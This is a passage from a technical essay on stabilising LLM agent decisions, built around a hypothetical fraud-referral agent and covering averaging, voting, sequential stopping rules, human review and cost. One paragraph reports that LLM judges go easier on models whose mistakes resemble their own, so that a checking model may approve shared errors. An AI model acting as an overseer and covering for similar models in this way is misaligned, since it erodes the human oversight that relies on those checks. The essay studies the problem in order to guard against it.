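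Because the employees read the same messages and applied the same standard, much of their disagreement must have been about how to interpret them. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, also based on the Journal's reporting, describes a wider dispute at a meeting held to settle the criteria using about ten cases. The investigations team wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that the company usually sent to the police. The legal team put more weight on privacy, and the company said an unexpected police visit can distress a young person and their family.

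OpenAI had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played one in detail and uploaded a map of his school, and who has committed no violence that employees know of. The two teams disagreed about W and M in the cost formula as well as about p, and reading the messages more carefully cannot settle the disagreement about W and M.

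OpenAI has since changed its standard. It now says that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time for a threat to count, and that it would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it appeared today. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for that figure. It implies an annual rate at least 25 times the 15 to 30 referrals a year that Mint reports. Without knowing how many cases staff reviewed, outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase comes from a lower threshold rather than more users or better detection. Anthropic has also made such reports. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa counts two in six weeks and says the company has published no threshold for them.

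### Confident errors that reviewers never see

Sending only near-cutoff cases to reviewers can leave confident mistakes uncorrected. *Classification with Reject Option* distinguishes cases rejected because the evidence is ambiguous from cases rejected because they are unlike anything in the training data. A review zone around the cutoff catches the first kind but can miss the second, because the model may still give a confident estimate. For example, if the accounts agent's training data included no legitimate suppliers that bill in small instalments, the agent might give such a supplier a 0.95 probability of fraud on every run.

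*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) measured how many errors escape human review in this way. Its system predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. The first version sent 72.1% of its would-be errors to human review, and wrong automatic decisions made up 3.8% of all cases. After recalibration and stricter thresholds, the system sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to review, and wrong automatic decisions fell to 0.5% of all cases.

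The improvement required a lot of human work. The tuned system's automatic decisions were 96.8% accurate. If the 3.2% that were wrong amount to 0.5% of all cases, the system decided only about 16% of cases and left 84% to people. Saka also removed one method of combining evidence, Dempster–Shafer fusion, because its confident verdicts were wrong more often than chance. A review zone based on confidence would have let those errors through.

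The company can find errors outside the zone only if reviewers also check some matters that the agent treats as clear. In the caseload above, the agent automatically refers 139 of every 10,000 matters, so people could check all of them, raising the number of reviews from 220 to 359. A person would then review every case before a supplier faced an investigation. Checking the roughly 9,640 matters below 0.75 would take far too long, but a random sample would let the company estimate how many frauds the agent is missing.

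## When a stable decision is consistently wrong

An agent that gives an honest supplier a 0.95 probability of fraud on every run never changes its decision, and it is wrong every time. Most estimates contain both bias and noise, and their proportions determine whether averaging and voting make an agent more accurate or only more consistent.

### Three parts of the error

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the arithmetic to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. As in Hägele and colleagues' study, the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. For an agent that judges many different cases, it helps to divide the bias again, as Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, do for numerical guesses. The error of a single estimate then has three parts:

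- the *overall bias*, which is the agent's average error across all cases;
- the *item-level error*, which is the further error that every run makes on one particular case;
- the noise, which differs from run to run.

The accounts agent's error is the gap between its estimate and the probability that the evidence justifies, which is the share of matters with the same evidence that would turn out to be fraud. Suppose the agent's estimates are 0.03 too high on average. For a supplier that bills in small instalments, they might be a further 0.07 too high, because the agent mistakes the instalments for an attempt to stay below the signature limit. On one run, noise might then lower the estimate by 0.04.

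Let A be the variance of the item-level error from case to case, and B the average variance of the noise. If the runs on each case are independent, the average of N estimates has

mean squared error = bias² + A + B/N

where "bias" is the overall bias. Only the last term shrinks as N grows. Using a median or a trimmed mean makes no difference to the other two, since if every estimate is 0.07 too high, so is their median.

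Suppose the item-level error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the noise has its usual standard deviation of 0.05. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is then 0.116 for a single estimate and 0.105 for an average of 25. Averaging more estimates could not reduce it below 0.104.

The *effective number of estimates* expresses the same limit. Let ρ be the item-level error's share of the variance, A/(A + B). Then

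effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Batra and colleagues applied this formula to three debaters. Here ρ is 0.8, so for accuracy across the caseload, leaving aside the overall bias, 25 estimates count as only 1.24 independent ones, and no number of estimates can count as more than 1.25. For the flip rate on a given case, they still count as 25, because their noise is independent. More estimates can therefore make an agent far more consistent while hardly improving its accuracy.

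### When averaging makes a decision worse

Take the case centred at 0.82, and suppose that the evidence justifies a probability of only 0.75. The agent should let the matter pass, but a single run refers it 66% of the time, and averaging raises that figure. If the evidence instead justifies 0.85, a referral is correct and averaging removes most of the errors:

| Estimates averaged | Flip rate | Wrong decisions if the evidence justifies 0.75 | Wrong decisions if it justifies 0.85 |
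|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| 9 | 20% | 88% | 12% |
| 25 | 4% | 98% | 2% |

The flip rate is the same in both situations, so it gives no hint of which one the company is in.

Across many cases like this one, averaging helps if the centre of the scores is usually on the correct side of the cutoff. If the centre is on the correct side in 70% of cases, a single run is right 56% of the time and an average of 25 runs is right 69% of the time. If it is on the correct side in only 40% of cases, averaging 25 runs lowers accuracy from 47% to 40%.

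Voting has the same limit. In a companion study, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show that as votes accumulate, accuracy approaches the share of cases on which the model's most common answer is correct. For yes/no decisions, they also prove a limit on how far voting can change accuracy:

largest possible change = 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ)

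Here a is the average accuracy of one run, and ρ is the correlation, across cases, between whether one run is right and whether another is. If single runs are right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.9, voting can change accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, regardless of the number of runs.

Researchers tested 13 open-weight models on mathematics and knowledge questions. On GSM8K, one agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of thirty agents was right on 54.4% of the problems, but voting was barely more accurate than a single agent. Most of these models had to answer before giving reasons, which probably explains why they gained so much less from voting than the models in the original self-consistency experiments.

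### The Fermi study

Fortuna and Bertalanič, whose paper supplied the three-part split, made the most detailed measurement of shared error. They used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities people can only estimate, such as how much coffee visitors to a conference drank. Fifteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answered 529 of these questions in teams of 2 to 30 identical copies. The analysis covers 2.51 million answers the copies gave before seeing one another's.

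Because the answers range from tiny fractions to very large numbers, the researchers measured error in powers of ten and averaged each team's answers on that scale. Depending on the model, a single copy came within a factor of about three of the true value on 12% to 34% of questions and missed by a factor of more than 100 on 30% to 63%.

Teams of thirty copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7% across models, and by 5.4% for the model that gained most. If the copies' errors on each question had been just as large but equally likely to fall above or below the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

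The shortfall came mainly from errors that the copies shared on each question. This item-level error made up a median of 90.6% of the variance, so thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Dependence between teammates does not explain the shortfall, because their remaining errors were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032) once the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at roughly two million. This tendency accounted for a median of only 17% of the item-level variance, and the rest followed no such simple pattern.

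The teams then debated, and each agent revised its answer twice. In teams of five, the typical spread of answers fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents ended with exactly the same number on at least half the questions. The item-level variance fell by a median of 0.9%. Averaging and debate together reduced error by 2.1% compared with a single agent, but required fifteen times as many answers.

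In a second set of runs, some agents revised twice without seeing any teammate's answer. Their team error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 for agents that debated, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of their answers rose from 0.221 to 0.427, whereas debate reduced it to 0.048. Debate therefore produced the agreement, while the small gain in accuracy came from another attempt. A software fault had shown agents a misread version of a teammate's answer in 22.5% of the teams, but excluding those teams did not change the results.

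More random variation did not help either. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 for four of the models quadrupled the spread but changed the error of a ten-agent team by at most about 1%.

### From guessing quantities to judging evidence

The formula also applies to the accounts agent, but the 90.6% figure may not. If a model hasn't learned how much coffee people drink, nothing in the question can correct its estimate, which can be off by a factor of a thousand. The accounts agent works from the invoices, and its estimates must fall between 0 and 1. The models in the study were also fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off.

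Shared error can be a smaller part of the total even in numerical guessing. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, shared error made up a median of 76% of the total, and using a team of thirty reduced the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 21.7%. In the AIA Forecaster study of real-world events, an average of ten forecasts did much better than a single one, so noise must have made up a larger part of the error there.

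A researcher can calculate the error on each Fermi question because the answer is known, but a fraud investigation ends with only a yes or a no, so the company can't tell from one outcome whether an estimate of 0.82 should have been 0.75. It can estimate shared error only for groups of similar matters, such as all suppliers that bill in instalments.

### When different models make the same mistake

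Combining models from different companies may not correct the errors that copies of one model share, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

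In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. They also had nine models judge other models' answers as right or wrong. The judges were more lenient toward models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. If the company has a second model check the accounts agent's referrals, that model may approve errors it would have made itself.

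These studies used general knowledge questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer to weighing evidence, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The nine judges came from seven model families. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. On one set of 1,000 pairs, the judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%.

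Studies of other panels report similar estimates. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.88 independent votes. Adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.83 because the weaker models made different mistakes. However, more independent votes did not always make the majority more accurate. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 models that answer questions about images were equivalent to about three independent ones. On 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, the best model was right but was outvoted. Combining each model family's answers into one vote before voting across families corrected roughly a fifth to a quarter of those errors, but reduced accuracy somewhat on easier questions.

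More models cannot solve the problem if their errors all share a common cause. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive the lowest error rate that any number of equally accurate models can reach:

lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − accuracy)/√ρ)

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Each model has a hidden score drawn from a bell curve and errs when that score falls too low, and ρ is the correlation between the models' scores. If each model is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.5, no rule for combining the answers can bring the error rate below about 12%.

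*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that none of the models had.

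The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so the paper's conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the best models. The average model scored 0.746. Voting is a reasonable choice for a company that doesn't know which model is best for its work. Finding the best model requires labelled cases, and once the company has those, it may not need the vote. The best judge in Kohli's study differed between the two sets, so a general leaderboard can't replace testing on one's own cases.

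The Fermi study's results were also mixed. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of copies of just one of those models. That reduction was several times the gain from adding copies of the same model. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

Shared errors also affect people and suppliers judged by several companies. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen LLM and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Some of those rejections are fair, since a poor candidate should rank low everywhere, but a supplier that one company's agent has wrongly flagged cannot assume that another company's agent will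 judge it independently.

### Judges that are consistent and biased

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured both consistency and bias in the same 21 models, using about 541,000 judgments comparing pairs of answers. They measured consistency by repeating the same comparisons at temperature 0. They measured position bias by presenting each pair in both orders and recording how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half.

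Two of the 16 judges that took both tests were highly consistent but strongly biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency, the highest in the study, but its position bias was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for consistency and 0.125 for bias. A developer who tested these judges only by rerunning them would have rated them highly and missed the bias.

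The paper's caption for this result describes the most reproducible judges as among the least valid, which is too strong for a finding about two models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 for consistency with a position bias of only 0.038. A highly consistent judge can have a large or small bias, so consistency and bias need separate tests. The researchers switched off reasoning in the models that had it, and the results might differ with it on.

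They recommend a check with five steps:

1. Correct the judge's agreement with human labels for chance.
2. Present every pair in both orders.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times.
4. Use at least two benchmarks of different kinds.
5. If consistency is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Correcting for chance is very important for the accounts agent because only about 2% of the matters in its caseload have a centre of 0.80 or more. An agent that never referred anything would agree with the company's rule on about 98% of matters on every run. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, would be 0.

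### Whether stabilizing a decision hides its bias

Averaging can make an error harder to notice. If the agent refers a supplier on Monday and clears it on Tuesday, somebody may open the file to find out why. If the agent averages 25 estimates and refers the supplier on both days, people no longer have that reason to check the file.

Disagreement among judges can be a useful warning. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 63% for the majority when they disagreed. Even the unanimous verdicts were right far less often than they would have been if the judges were independent. A company that stored only the panel's verdicts couldn't tell the unanimous ones from the split ones. It can keep that information by showing reviewers the spread along with the average, as in "0.82, from estimates between 0.72 and 0.93".

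A narrow spread, however, doesn't show that an estimate is right. Before the Fermi teams debated, the typical spread within a team of five was 0.2 orders of magnitude, while the average error was 2.3, so the runs' disagreement was a poor guide to how wrong they were. Their agreement after the debate was even less informative, as in Batra and colleagues' experiment, where there were unanimous errors after debate.

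Kahneman defends noise reduction with an equation in which mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, so reducing noise improves the estimates even if the bias remains. In the case above, where the centre is 0.82 and the evidence justifies 0.75, the mean squared error of a single estimate is 0.07² + 0.05², or 0.0074. Averaging 25 estimates reduces it by about a third, to 0.0050, but raises the share of wrong decisions from 66% to 98%. This happens because the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the estimate falls, and averaging removes most of the low estimates that gave the right decision. Kahneman's argument therefore supports averaging when the company uses the number itself, for example to rank suppliers for an audit. With a fixed cutoff, it supports averaging only if the centre is usually on the right side.

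Less noise can also make bias easier to find. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare teams firing at a target. When all of one team's shots land in the same wrong place, an observer can predict where the next will land and look for a cause, such as a bent sight. The pattern is harder to see if the shots are scattered.

How much this helps the company depends on the test. Suppose it wants to know whether leftover text from an earlier task lowers the agent's estimate by 0.04. The difference between one estimate with the text and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.07, which would hide the effect. Averaging 25 estimates on each side reduces the standard deviation to 0.014, which makes the effect easy to detect. Averaging helps much less when the company compares estimates with investigation results, because each result is either fraud or no fraud.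 At a probability of 0.80, that outcome has a standard deviation of 0.40, so removing noise of 0.05 from the estimates barely changes how many results the company needs.

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Kahneman goes further and says that reducing noise will almost certainly reduce bias. He is talking about procedures that make people break a problem into parts and judge each part on the facts before forming an overall view. Such a procedure might change the accounts agent's centre for a case, but averaging the agent's existing estimates cannot.

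### Tests that can reveal bias

A company can measure noise by repeating a question, without knowing the correct answer, but it needs cases with known outcomes to measure overall accuracy. To estimate the true fraud rate among matters rated near 0.80 to within 5 percentage points, it would need the results of about 250 investigations. In the caseload described earlier, only about 220 of every 10,000 matters have estimates between 0.75 and 0.85, so collecting those results could take a while. The company would also need outcomes from the random sample of matters below 0.75.

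With enough outcomes, the company can recalibrate the agent, as in the earlier example where a stated 0.90 meant a true rate of 0.80. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested a simple version of this on the Fermi answers. They fitted a straight line from each model's average estimate to the truth on nine tenths of the questions, then applied it to the rest. For teams of thirty, this correction increased the median error reduction from 1.5% to 4.3%. It removed the overall bias but barely changed the item-level variance.

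Recalibration gives the same correction to every case with the same estimate. Suppose two suppliers both have an average estimate of 0.82, but the evidence justifies 0.75 for one and 0.89 for the other, with the cutoff in between. Any correction based on the estimate alone will leave both on the same side of the cutoff, so one decision will be wrong. To separate them, the company needs other information about the suppliers. For example, if it finds that the agent's estimates are too high for suppliers that bill in instalments, it can lower the estimates for that group.

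Other tests don't require known outcomes. They change something that should affect the estimate, or something that shouldn't, and check whether the estimate changes as it should. The company can swap the order of the accusation and the supplier's explanation, or ask for the probability that the invoices are honest. It can also run a case in a different setting. Xie and Alanwar compared majority decisions over fifteen batches with solo decisions and found disagreement that rerunning either method would have missed.

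*CogBias* (2026) lists systematic errors that researchers look for in language models, including base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is. Suppose invoices just below the signature limit are 20 times as common among fraudulent suppliers as among honest ones. If 2% of suppliers commit fraud, a supplier with such invoices has a 0.29 probability of being fraudulent. The probability would be 0.80 only if one supplier in six committed fraud. The company could give the agent the same file with each of these base rates. An agent that answers about 0.80 both times is ignoring the base rate, and averaging its repeated answers would not reveal the error.

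A model may also favour certain numbers whatever the question. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures this by asking a model for random numbers within the scoring range and recording the probability it gives each one. If the accounts agent often picks 85 when asked for a random number, the company should be suspicious of its estimates of 0.85.

Tests of this kind find only the biases someone thinks to look for. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that using several judges, reporting their agreement and reversing the order of answers do not address biases that all the judges share. Its LLM judges' ratings of other models' behaviour matched those models' descriptions of themselves, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. The human ratings showed that the match was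 misleading, and adding more LLM judges would have made it look more convincing.

In a single doubtful case, new evidence can correct an error that repeating the judgment cannot. Suppose the agent puts the probability of fraud at 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. The company then telephones the warehouse, which confirms the delivery. If that confirmation is five times as likely when the supplier is honest as when it is fraudulent, the odds of fraud fall to 0.8 to 1 and the probability to 0.44. The evidence must come from a source the supplier does not control, since a supplier could forge a delivery note. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that looking up facts specific to each question might reduce item-level error, but they have not tested this.

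## What stability costs and how the methods combine

The table shows the results of applying each of the six methods to the accounts agent. Flip rates are for the case centred at 0.82, and reviews and missed matters are counted per 10,000 matters in the caseload described earlier. A missed matter is one centred at 0.80 or more that the agent does not refer. These figures are calculated from the example, and only the last column reports experiments on language models.

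| Method | Flip rate | Calls and delay | Human reviews | Matters missed | Error it leaves | Measured in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 45% | 1 | 0 | 32 | Noise and bias | |
| Average of nine | 20% | 9, in parallel | 0 | 12 | Bias | Flips fell by 40–51% |
| Majority of nine | 27% | 9, in parallel | 0 | 15 | Bias | Flips fell by 40–48% |
| Debate between three copies, one round | 37–40% | 6, in two rounds | 0 | 20–23 | Bias, with more agreement | Accuracy and agreement, not flips between debates |
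| Margin of 0.082 | 19%, but 50% at a centre of 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 109 | Bias, and flips at the new line | Accuracy of stricter votes |
| Hysteresis, 0.75–0.85 | 35% between two copies | 1 per check, about 4 checks to open an inquiry | 0 | 20 at any one time | Bias, and chance results that last | No direct test |
| Human review, 0.75–0.85 | 4% refer on one run and pass on the other | 1, plus the wait for a reviewer | 220 | 7, plus reviewers' misses | Reviewers' disagreement and confident errors | Accuracy of reviewers |

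Averaging misses fewer matters than any other automatic method. The measured reductions for averaging and voting come from Xie and Alanwar's batch experiment, whose nine runs were not independent.

### Sampling until the answer is clear

Nine estimates are too many for a supplier at 0.20 and too few for one at 0.81. Adaptive sampling adjusts the number to the case:

1. Draw three estimates, each from a different wording.
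2. Stop if their average is clearly on one side of 0.80.
3. Otherwise draw more, checking again each time, up to a limit of 25.

If 90% of cases stop after 3 calls and the other 10% need all 25, the average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 25 = 5.2 calls per case instead of 25. In the accounts agent's caseload, few matters lie near 0.80, so about 97% would stop after three estimates under the rule below.

That rule comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares two hypotheses, here that the centre is 0.82 and that it is 0.78. After each estimate, the test calculates how many times more probable all the estimates so far are under the first hypothesis than under the second. With bell-curve noise,

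ln(ratio) = 2 × 0.02 × (sum of the distances from 0.80)/0.05²

Estimates below 0.80 have negative distances. To limit each kind of error to about 5%, the test stops when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, which is 19, or falls to 1/19. That happens when the sum of the distances reaches +0.184 or −0.184. If the first five estimates are 0.84, 0.79, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.83, the sum is 0.09 after three, 0.16 after four and 0.19 after five, so the agent refers the matter after the fifth.

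Dividing 0.184 by the number of estimates shows how far the average must be from the cutoff:

| Estimates so far | Refer if the average is at least | Keep paying if it is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.763 |
| 9 | 0.820 | 0.780 |
| 15 | 0.812 | 0.788 |
| 25 | 0.807 | 0.793 |

The test is therefore a margin on both sides of the cutoff that narrows as estimates accumulate. For the case centred at 0.82, it uses about ten estimates on average. If the agent decides by the mean of its estimates when it reaches the limit, the flip rate is about 8%, compared with 18% when it always takes ten estimates. With a fixed number of estimates, the agent would need about 19 to match the test's flip rate.

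*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best fixed plan can require four times as many answers as the best sequential one when each answer carries little information. The factor is about two here because it approaches four only when the permitted error is very small. The paper's model also assumes that repeated answers are independent given the truth, which is false when they share a bias.

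The same test works on votes, but it needs more of them. In this case, stopping when one side leads by five votes takes about 15 calls on average and gives a similar flip rate.

The company should take the formula's noise value from a pilot, not from the first three estimates, which may agree by luck. But noise also varies between cases, so *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) allocates more calls to the items whose scores vary most. The company could use the pilot's value of 0.05 as a minimum and raise it when a case's estimates are more scattered.

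### Savings measured on language models

*ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) applied Wald's test to repeated answers from OpenAI models, comparing the two most common answers to each question. Two versions of the test used 57% to 89% fewer tokens than a vote over 40 answers. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the vote's in four of the five experimental settings and rose in the fifth. To cut delay, the program requested two or three answers at a time.

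Much of that saving would not help the accounts agent. Lee and colleagues set the test to stop sampling on weak evidence when no answer dominated, and to return whichever answer was ahead. This suits maths problems, where a model with no dominant answer is usually wrong anyway. For a fraud decision, it would stop sampling early on exactly the cases that flip.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) weights each answer by a measure of the model's confidence and stops when one answer's score is high enough. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of a full vote. It too returns the leading answer if it reaches the call limit first.

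A more cautious rule stops only when the remaining votes can no longer change the result. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) found that this rule saved 28% to 30% of calls with a budget of 16 and changed no decisions. It also proves that no rule with that guarantee can save more than half of the calls. Statistical stopping rules saved more calls but changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 results. For the accounts agent, the cautious rule would have the same flip rate as the full vote.

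Other designs make no decision when the evidence stays unclear. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 80 grade-school maths questions. The design sampled 22.3% fewer answers than a fixed eight per question, but left 18.8% of the questions unanswered. In simulations where the leading answer was 40 percentage points ahead of the next, the version with a formal guarantee answered only 3.3% of questions, although it could draw up to 1,000 samples. A looser version answered about 97% with an average of 39 samples, but its error limits are based on testing rather than proof.

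*Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Karnam and Joshi, 2026) applies a similar rule to screening text for signs of self-harm. Three models in turn could label a text safe or unsafe or pass it on, and texts that all three passed on went to a clinician. On 161 examples, the system wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe texts, compared with 15.9% for a single call. Those rates exclude the texts sent to a clinician, so some of the improvement comes from removing the hardest cases. The method also needs many calls, theoretically about 90 at each stage for a text whose leading label is 50 points ahead.

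### Why the first crossing is not enough

Suppose the company replaces Wald's rule with a simpler one that draws up to 25 estimates and refers the matter as soon as the running average reaches 0.80. A matter centred at 0.78 should pass. A single estimate refers it 34% of the time and an average of 25 only 2% of the time, but the simpler rule refers it about 54% of the time. When a matter is centred exactly at 0.80, the simpler rule refers it 89% of the time.

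The rule checks the average up to 25 times and stops the first time it crosses the line, even if noise caused the crossing and later estimates could have brought the average back. Wald's rule also checks after every estimate, but early on it requires a much larger distance from the cutoff.

Published stopping rules can have a milder form of this fault. Lee and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Adaptive Consistency, for ignoring the extra false positives that come from repeatedly checking the results. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) also notes that Adaptive Consistency's confidence threshold does not necessarily limit the chance of stopping on the wrong majority. *CITE* (2026) is part of newer work on "anytime-valid" tests, whose error limits hold no matter when the user stops.

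### One procedure for the accounts agent

The methods fit together as follows:

1. Define fraud in the question, check the wordings against past cases, and correct the cutoff for calibration. If the agent is well calibrated, the cutoff stays at 0.80.
2. Draw three estimates in parallel, each in a fresh conversation with a different wording and no text from other tasks.
3. Let ordinary code apply Wald's rule. Draw further estimates in groups of four, so that even the hardest case takes about seven rounds.
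4. At the upper boundary, open an internal inquiry. At the lower one, keep paying. After 25 estimates without a result, give a person the original files.
5. Evaluate the matter again only when new evidence arrives. An open inquiry closes only if a later evaluation reaches the lower boundary.
6. Before any report outside the company, require three evaluations in a row, each after new evidence and each with an average of at least 0.88 over nine or more estimates. A person then decides.
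7. Record every estimate with its wording, the average, the spread and the decision.

Step 4 sends only about 13 of every 10,000 matters to a person. That is enough to deal with noise, but the review-cost formula may justify a much wider review zone. People should still check a sample of the automatic decisions for confident errors.

If a wrong referral is worse than a missed one, the company can raise the upper boundary. Limiting wrong referrals to about 1% for a matter centred at 0.78 raises the required sum of distances from 0.184 to 0.285. After nine estimates, the agent needs an average of 0.832 to refer the matter.

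Step 6 applies the persistence rule to whole evaluations because an outside report is irreversible. When each evaluation averages nine estimates, a matter centred at 0.80 practically never reaches 0.88. A matter centred at 0.85 reaches it in about 4% of evaluations, and one centred at 0.90 in about 88%. Under the persistence rule, reporting a matter centred at 0.90 therefore takes about four evaluations on average.

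### Which order matters

Checks for bias have to come before averaging, since averaging the answers to a misleading question produces the wrong answer more reliably. The code should average the estimates before comparing them with the cutoff, because comparing each one first turns the average into a vote. The agent should record its estimates before it reads any argument about them, whether from another model or from the supplier.

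When a case is still undecided after 25 estimates, the next step should be to look for new evidence rather than hold a debate. A debate between copies of the agent reuses the same invoices, and under the assumptions of Choi and colleagues' theorem, it does not change the expected answer. Different models may notice different things in the files, but a debate between them still adds no new evidence.

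A call to the warehouse can settle the case. In the earlier example, a confirmed delivery lowered the probability of fraud from 0.80 to 0.44. If warehouses confirm the delivery for 90% of honest suppliers and 18% of fraudulent ones, the probability rises from 0.80 to 0.97 when the warehouse does not confirm. Either answer puts the case more than three standard deviations from the cutoff.

The evidence for passing unclear cases to a stronger model is mixed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* recommends it to save money, with a threshold set on labelled cases. But the cheaper judge's confidence predicted its errors less well on pairs of answers with misleading style. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) found that averaging several scores and adding a one-sentence criterion for each type of task produced nearly all the available gains. Switching to a larger model when scores varied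 did not reliably improve on that at a comparable cost.

### What repeated calls cost

According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Fable. If a supplier's files take up 20,000 tokens and each answer takes up 500, one call to Astra costs $0.16 for input and $0.02 for output.

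Repeated calls can share most of the input cost through caching, where the provider stores its processing of a shared prompt. Storing the files for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and each later call reads them for $0.40 per million ($0.20 with Fable 5.2).

| Calls per matter | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.18 | |
| 5.2 on average | $0.94 | $0.34 |
| 9 | $1.62 | $0.44 |
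| 25 | $4.50 | $0.89 |

Caching cuts the price of 25 calls by 80%, but only if the prompts begin with the same text, so the documents should come first and the varied question last. Each document order needs its own cached copy, so a company might use two or three orders and spread the wordings across them. Caching doesn't reduce the price of output. If the agent writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning each time, 25 calls cost about $5.39 with caching and $9.00 without.

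Waiting longer for results also saves money. OpenAI charges 30% less for eligible background requests that can take up to two hours and 40% less for those that can take up to eight. A smaller model saves even more. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at one eightieth of Astra's price, though the company using it would have to measure Luna's noise and bias afresh.

A human review costs far more than repeated model calls. The $500 assumed for a review in the earlier example would pay for about 560 decisions of 25 cached calls each. Even a half-hour check at an assumed $60 an hour costs $30, or 34 times as much as the 25 calls.

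Extra calls can therefore pay for themselves by reducing reviews. In the earlier caseload, averaging nine estimates allowed a narrower review zone, which cut reviews from 220 to 70 per 10,000 matters. The extra calls cost about $2,600, and the 150 avoided reviews save $75,000. This comparison assumes that reviews serve only to prevent flips. If they also catch the agent's bias, more calls cannot replace that benefit.

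### Testing the whole procedure

To measure stability, the company should run the entire procedure twice on the same matters and count how many final decisions differ. Measuring only the noise in single estimates would miss the effects of the stopping rule, the cutoffs and the reviewers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make model testing cheaper, similarly argues that validation has to test the decision rule itself.

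The second run should change everything that ought not to affect the decision, including the wording, the document order and the reviewers, who should not know the first decision. Repeating the run unchanged can miss much of the instability. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), the models' advice differed in 7.1% of comparisons when researchers repeated the same prompt, and in 34.3% when they described the same probabilities once as gains and once as losses. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that select genes for further research, some prompts gave nearly the same list on every run, but a small change of wording produced a very different list.

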